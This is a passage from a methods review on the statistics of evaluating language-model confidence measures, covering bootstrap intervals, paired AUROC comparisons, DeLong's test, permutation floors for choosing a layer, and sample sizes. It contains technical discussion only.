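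The bootstrap fails when the separation is perfect. A linear probe on the 4.5-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 1.000, with a reported interval from 1.000 to 1.000. Every resampled list contains only names that the probe ranked correctly, so every resampled AUROC is also 1. Suppose that 7% of all famous athletes ranked below every invented one. The true AUROC would be 0.93, but a random sample of 42 famous athletes would include none of the misranked ones about one time in 20.

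Confidence intervals for accuracy are also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and it did so less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The usual interval has zero width when a model gets every question right, and it can extend past 100% when accuracy is close to 100%.

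In Mouchon's memory test, for example, the system recalled an average of 99.2% of fifty taught facts over five runs, with an interval of ±0.9 points, which extends to 100.1%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that stays between 0 and 100%. Treating the five runs as 250 separate facts gives a Wilson interval of 97.1% to 99.8%. If facts were repeated across runs, the interval would be wider.

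Resampling the wrong unit also makes intervals too narrow. In one task from the study of catalogue codes for cyberattack techniques, Li and colleagues had several responses to each prompt. Because responses to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, the researchers resampled whole prompts with all their responses. If a test has four questions about each invented concept, researchers should likewise resample concepts rather than questions.

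### Comparing two measures on the same concepts

Researchers often compare two confidence intervals by eye and conclude that the measures differ if the intervals don't overlap. This rule is safe when the intervals are sound, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. But the rule misses many real differences.

If two measures each have a standard error of 0.03, their 95% intervals overlap unless the AUROCs differ by more than 0.118. But a difference of 0.083 is statistically significant if the researcher tested the measures on different concepts. If the researcher used the same concepts and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, a difference of 0.037 is enough.

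Testing both confidence measures on the same concepts makes the difference between their AUROCs vary less, because a draw with unusually easy concepts raises both AUROCs and leaves the difference nearly unchanged. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as V₁ + V₂ − 2C, where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two AUROCs and C is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together.

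A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two AUROCs without a formula. It repeatedly resamples the concepts, computes both AUROCs on the same resampled list, and records the difference. Li and colleagues used this method to test whether adding internal activations to everything else they knew about a response improved error detection. With Qwen, the AUROC on the catalogue codes rose from 0.9889 to 0.9905, and the interval for the gain ran from 0.0006 to 0.0028.

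Separate intervals for the two AUROCs would have overlapped despite that gain of 0.0016. Each interval would have been about ±0.002 even if all 8,664 responses had been independent and half of them wrong. The gain is probably real, but it may be too small to matter to a user.

DeLong's test is a faster alternative to the paired bootstrap. For each known concept, it computes the share of novel concepts that score lower, and for each novel concept, the share of known concepts that score higher, counting ties as half. In the worked example, a model rated four known concepts 90, 80, 80 and 60 and four novel ones 80, 70, 40 and 30. The shares are 1, 0.875, 0.875 and 0.5 for the known concepts and 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1 for the novel ones.

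The variance of the AUROC is the variance of the first four shares divided by four, plus the variance of the other four divided by four. This comes to 0.047/4 + 0.057/4 = 0.026, which gives a standard error of 0.16, so an AUROC of 0.81 from eight concepts is barely distinguishable from chance. To compare two measures, the test calculates the shares for both and subtracts the variation they have in common.

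Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives 0.16 here. The molecular-modelling paper compared the two methods on forty sets of results from software that predicts which molecules bind to a protein. Their standard errors agreed closely, and the two largest differences were in sets with only eight and sixteen active molecules.

Hayes and colleagues report both bootstrap intervals and DeLong's test for their predictor of correct answers. The predictor's interval, 0.847 to 0.879, is so far above the interval for stated confidence, 0.590 to 0.624, that the test adds little. A paired comparison is more useful when the results are close, as they can be for two versions of the same predictor.

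In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) also base their claims of significance on paired bootstrap differences. They tested how well 27 confidence methods predict whether a model will click on the wrong part of a screen. They split the data into test and calibration sets with 50 random seeds, which shows how much the results depend on the split. But like repeated draws from a pool, the repeated splits add no new screens.

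### What a bootstrap holds fixed

A bootstrap over concepts or questions resamples scores from one prompt, so it doesn't measure how the results would change with a different wording. For example, with the standard wording, Phalod's self-check of Qwen 1.5B on TruthfulQA had an AUROC 0.063 lower than that of the mean log-probability (paired interval for the difference, −0.120 to −0.008). With the audit wording, its AUROC was 0.010 higher (−0.046 to 0.063).

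A researcher who tried only the standard wording would have reported that the self-check was significantly worse, while the audit wording alone would have shown no clear difference. Both intervals correctly describe the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but neither includes the uncertainty from the prompt. Estimating that requires writing several prompts in advance and reporting how the AUROC varies across them.

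Phalod's table has 20 such intervals without a correction for multiple comparisons. If the self-check were never better or worse than the simpler score, about one of the 20 would still exclude zero by chance. This is a good reason to distrust an interval that ends at 0.008, but not the largest effects, such as the gain of 0.331 for Qwen 7B on school science questions (interval 0.293 to 0.369).

A bootstrap also holds the model fixed. Kumar and colleagues ranked the confidence methods separately for each combination of model and dataset. Among the combinations with open-weight models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.705. Between open-weight and commercial models, the average was only 0.08, based on the eight methods that work on both. Even a narrow interval from one model therefore gives little indication of which measure would do best on a different kind of model.

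### How random ratings lower AUROC

Sampling during decoding affects only measures that depend on generated text. When Mouchon turned sampling on, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.51, while the detector's stayed the same. The detector doesn't depend on generated text, so its stability was guaranteed and isn't evidence that it is accurate.

Stated confidence should fall somewhat, because randomness in the ratings blurs the order of the concepts. Suppose each concept has an underlying confidence, and each sampled rating adds random noise to it. The underlying confidences of known and novel concepts follow two bell curves with averages δ apart, each with variance σ². The noise has variance τ², and the researcher averages k ratings per concept.

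The difference between a random known concept's average rating and a random novel one's then has a mean of δ and a variance of 2(σ² + τ²/k). The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2(σ² + τ²/k)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If δ, σ² and τ² all equal 1, the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 without noise and Φ(1/2) = 0.69 with a single noisy rating. Averaging five ratings raises it to 0.74 and averaging ten raises it to 0.75, but averaging more ratings cannot raise it above 0.76.

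Extra sampled answers make the estimate of a model's accuracy more precise without changing the expected accuracy. But averaging extra ratings raises the expected AUROC, so a study that averages ten ratings tends to get a higher AUROC than one that uses a single rating, even with the same model and concepts. Noise in the ratings pulls the AUROC towards 0.5 but never past it, so it can't explain a score of 0.292.

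The fall to 0.51 may not exceed the noise. Mouchon doesn't give an interval for the lower figure. If that figure also averages eight draws, and every draw in both tests used new concepts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.053. The fall of 0.108 would then be about two standard errors, which is borderline.

Using the same concepts in both tests would make the comparison more precise, while drawing them from a small pool would make it less precise. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two results, the fall would be 2.9 standard errors if each draw had new concepts, but only 1.4 if all the draws came from a pool of 30 and 30. Mouchon takes the fall as confirmation that the model's self-assessment is unstable, but the published figures are compatible with that without establishing it.

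The size of the fall, from 0.618 to 0.51, is another reason for caution. In the bell-curve model, noise with the same standard deviation as the underlying confidences would lower 0.618 only to 0.58. Lowering it to 0.51 would require a standard deviation 12 times as large. This could happen if the model gave nearly every concept the same rating under greedy decoding, so that tiny differences determined the order. Otherwise, chance variation in the draws probably explains much of the fall.

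A researcher could easily get better evidence by sampling ten ratings of each concept and comparing the AUROC of single, averaged and greedy ratings on the same concepts. If averaging brought the score back to about 0.62, random variation in the ratings would explain the drop. If the score stayed near 0.51, the greedy score was probably high by chance, or sampling changes the ratings in some way other than adding noise.

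### Choosing the best layer after looking

For concentration of activity, Brzezinka reports AUROCs from whichever layer and formula separated the names best. The smallest model has 32 layers, so two formulas give 64 chances to find a high score. Brzezinka also folds the AUROCs, replacing any value below 0.5 with one minus that value. Even a useless measure would therefore tend to score above 0.5, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline.

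A permutation floor gives the right threshold for judging the best AUROC. Software shuffles the labels "famous" and "invented" among the 84 names, so that they no longer carry information about the names. It then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of layer and formula, and records the best AUROC. After 10,000 shuffles, the floor is the value that only 5% of these AUROCs exceed.

The floors for concentration were between 0.70 and 0.72 across the four models, and those for the probe, with 1,000 shuffles, were between 0.72 and 0.74. A single formula at a layer fixed in advance would score above about 0.62 by luck in 5% of shuffles. The floors are higher than that because of the choice of layer and formula. The smallest model's floor of 0.70 is roughly what the best of 35 unrelated, useless measures would reach. That is fewer than the 64 measures Brzezinka tried, probably because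 neighbouring layers give similar scores.

Repeating the choice within every shuffle and using many shuffles are both essential. A single shuffle produced best scores of 0.62 to 0.64, which would have made a chance result of 0.70 look meaningful. Brzezinka's floors for telling right answers from wrong ones each come from one shuffle, which is another reason to treat those results as tentative.

A permutation floor shows whether luck could explain a result, but not how much the choice of layer inflated it. To measure that inflation, Brzezinka split the names in half at random 200 times, chose the layer and formula on one half, and computed the AUROC on the other. The average scores were between 0.93 and 0.97, at most 0.02 below the reported ones. Choosing the layer therefore inflated the main result only slightly, at least for names as different as those of celebrities and invented people.

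Results for individual layers are much less stable. A few neurons can have very large activations whatever the input, so Brzezinka caps the activations in each layer at their 99th percentile before measuring concentration. The table shows the entropy formula's results in the smallest model under different caps. Brzezinka ran this check on an earlier list with 41 names per group.

| Cap on activations | Best layer | Layer 22 |
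|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.910 | 0.509 |
| 99th percentile | 0.944 | 0.94 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.890 | 0.782 |
| None | 0.905 | 0.731 |

Layer 22 scored highest with the chosen cap, but its score fell to chance with a slightly stricter one. The best layer for each cap scored at least 0.89, so the model's activations do carry the signal, though it can't be attributed to layer 22 in particular. The chosen cap was also the most favourable of the four. The permutation floor doesn't account for that choice, but the results are far enough above the floor that this doesn't matter.

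Li and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer before they looked at any results, so they didn't need to adjust for layer selection. They used the layer 70% of the way through each model. This may not be the best layer, so the result could understate what the activations contain.

### How many concepts a comparison needs

Brzezinka advises against interpreting AUROC differences below about 0.05 when each side has 42 names. Many differences between confidence measures are that small, so researchers need to know how many concepts it takes to detect them.

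The number of concepts needed to evaluate a single measure depends heavily on how good the measure is. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* calculates that an interval of ±0.05 around an AUROC of 0.9 requires 158 cases, split evenly between the two classes. For an AUROC around 0.618, Hanley and McNeil's formula requires about 240 known and 240 novel concepts for the same precision.

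To compare two measures with AUROCs θ₁ and θ₂, the same review gives

n = [(Zα√(2V₁) + Zβ√(V₁ + V₂)) / (θ₂ − θ₁)]²

where n is the number of concepts on each side and V = θ/(2 − θ) + 2θ²/(1 + θ) − 2θ² for each measure. Zα is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and Zβ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that the researcher tests each measure on separate concepts. The last two columns of the table adjust it for measures tested on the same concepts, according to the correlation between the two AUROC estimates.

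| AUROCs to tell apart | Separate concepts | Same concepts, correlation 0.5 | Same concepts, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.85 | 590 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 140 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.60 and 0.65 | 990 | 490 | 200 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 240 | 120 | 50 |

Each number is how many known concepts the test needs, and it needs the same number of novel ones. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number needed. A test with 15 known and 15 novel concepts has fewer than any entry requires, but it can detect a gap as large as the one between Mouchon's detector and stated confidence.

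These figures are only a rough guide. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) plans a test to show that one classifier's AUROC is less than 0.05 below another's. With AUROCs near 0.80, a correlation of 0.8 and 30% of cases in one group, the test needs about 500 cases in total, or about 800 if the classifiers do worse than expected. The closest entry in the table is 240 in total. The planned test has a different hypothesis, uneven groups and another variance formula, so 240 is best treated as a minimum.

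The counts also assume that the concepts are independent, but invented concepts often aren't. PhantomBench, for example, builds many names around the same stock phrases, and a model that recognises one "Battle for" name as false may well recognise the others. Statisticians measure the effect of this similarity with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is how strongly items from the same source resemble each other. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the arithmetic problems. With ten variants of each template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.
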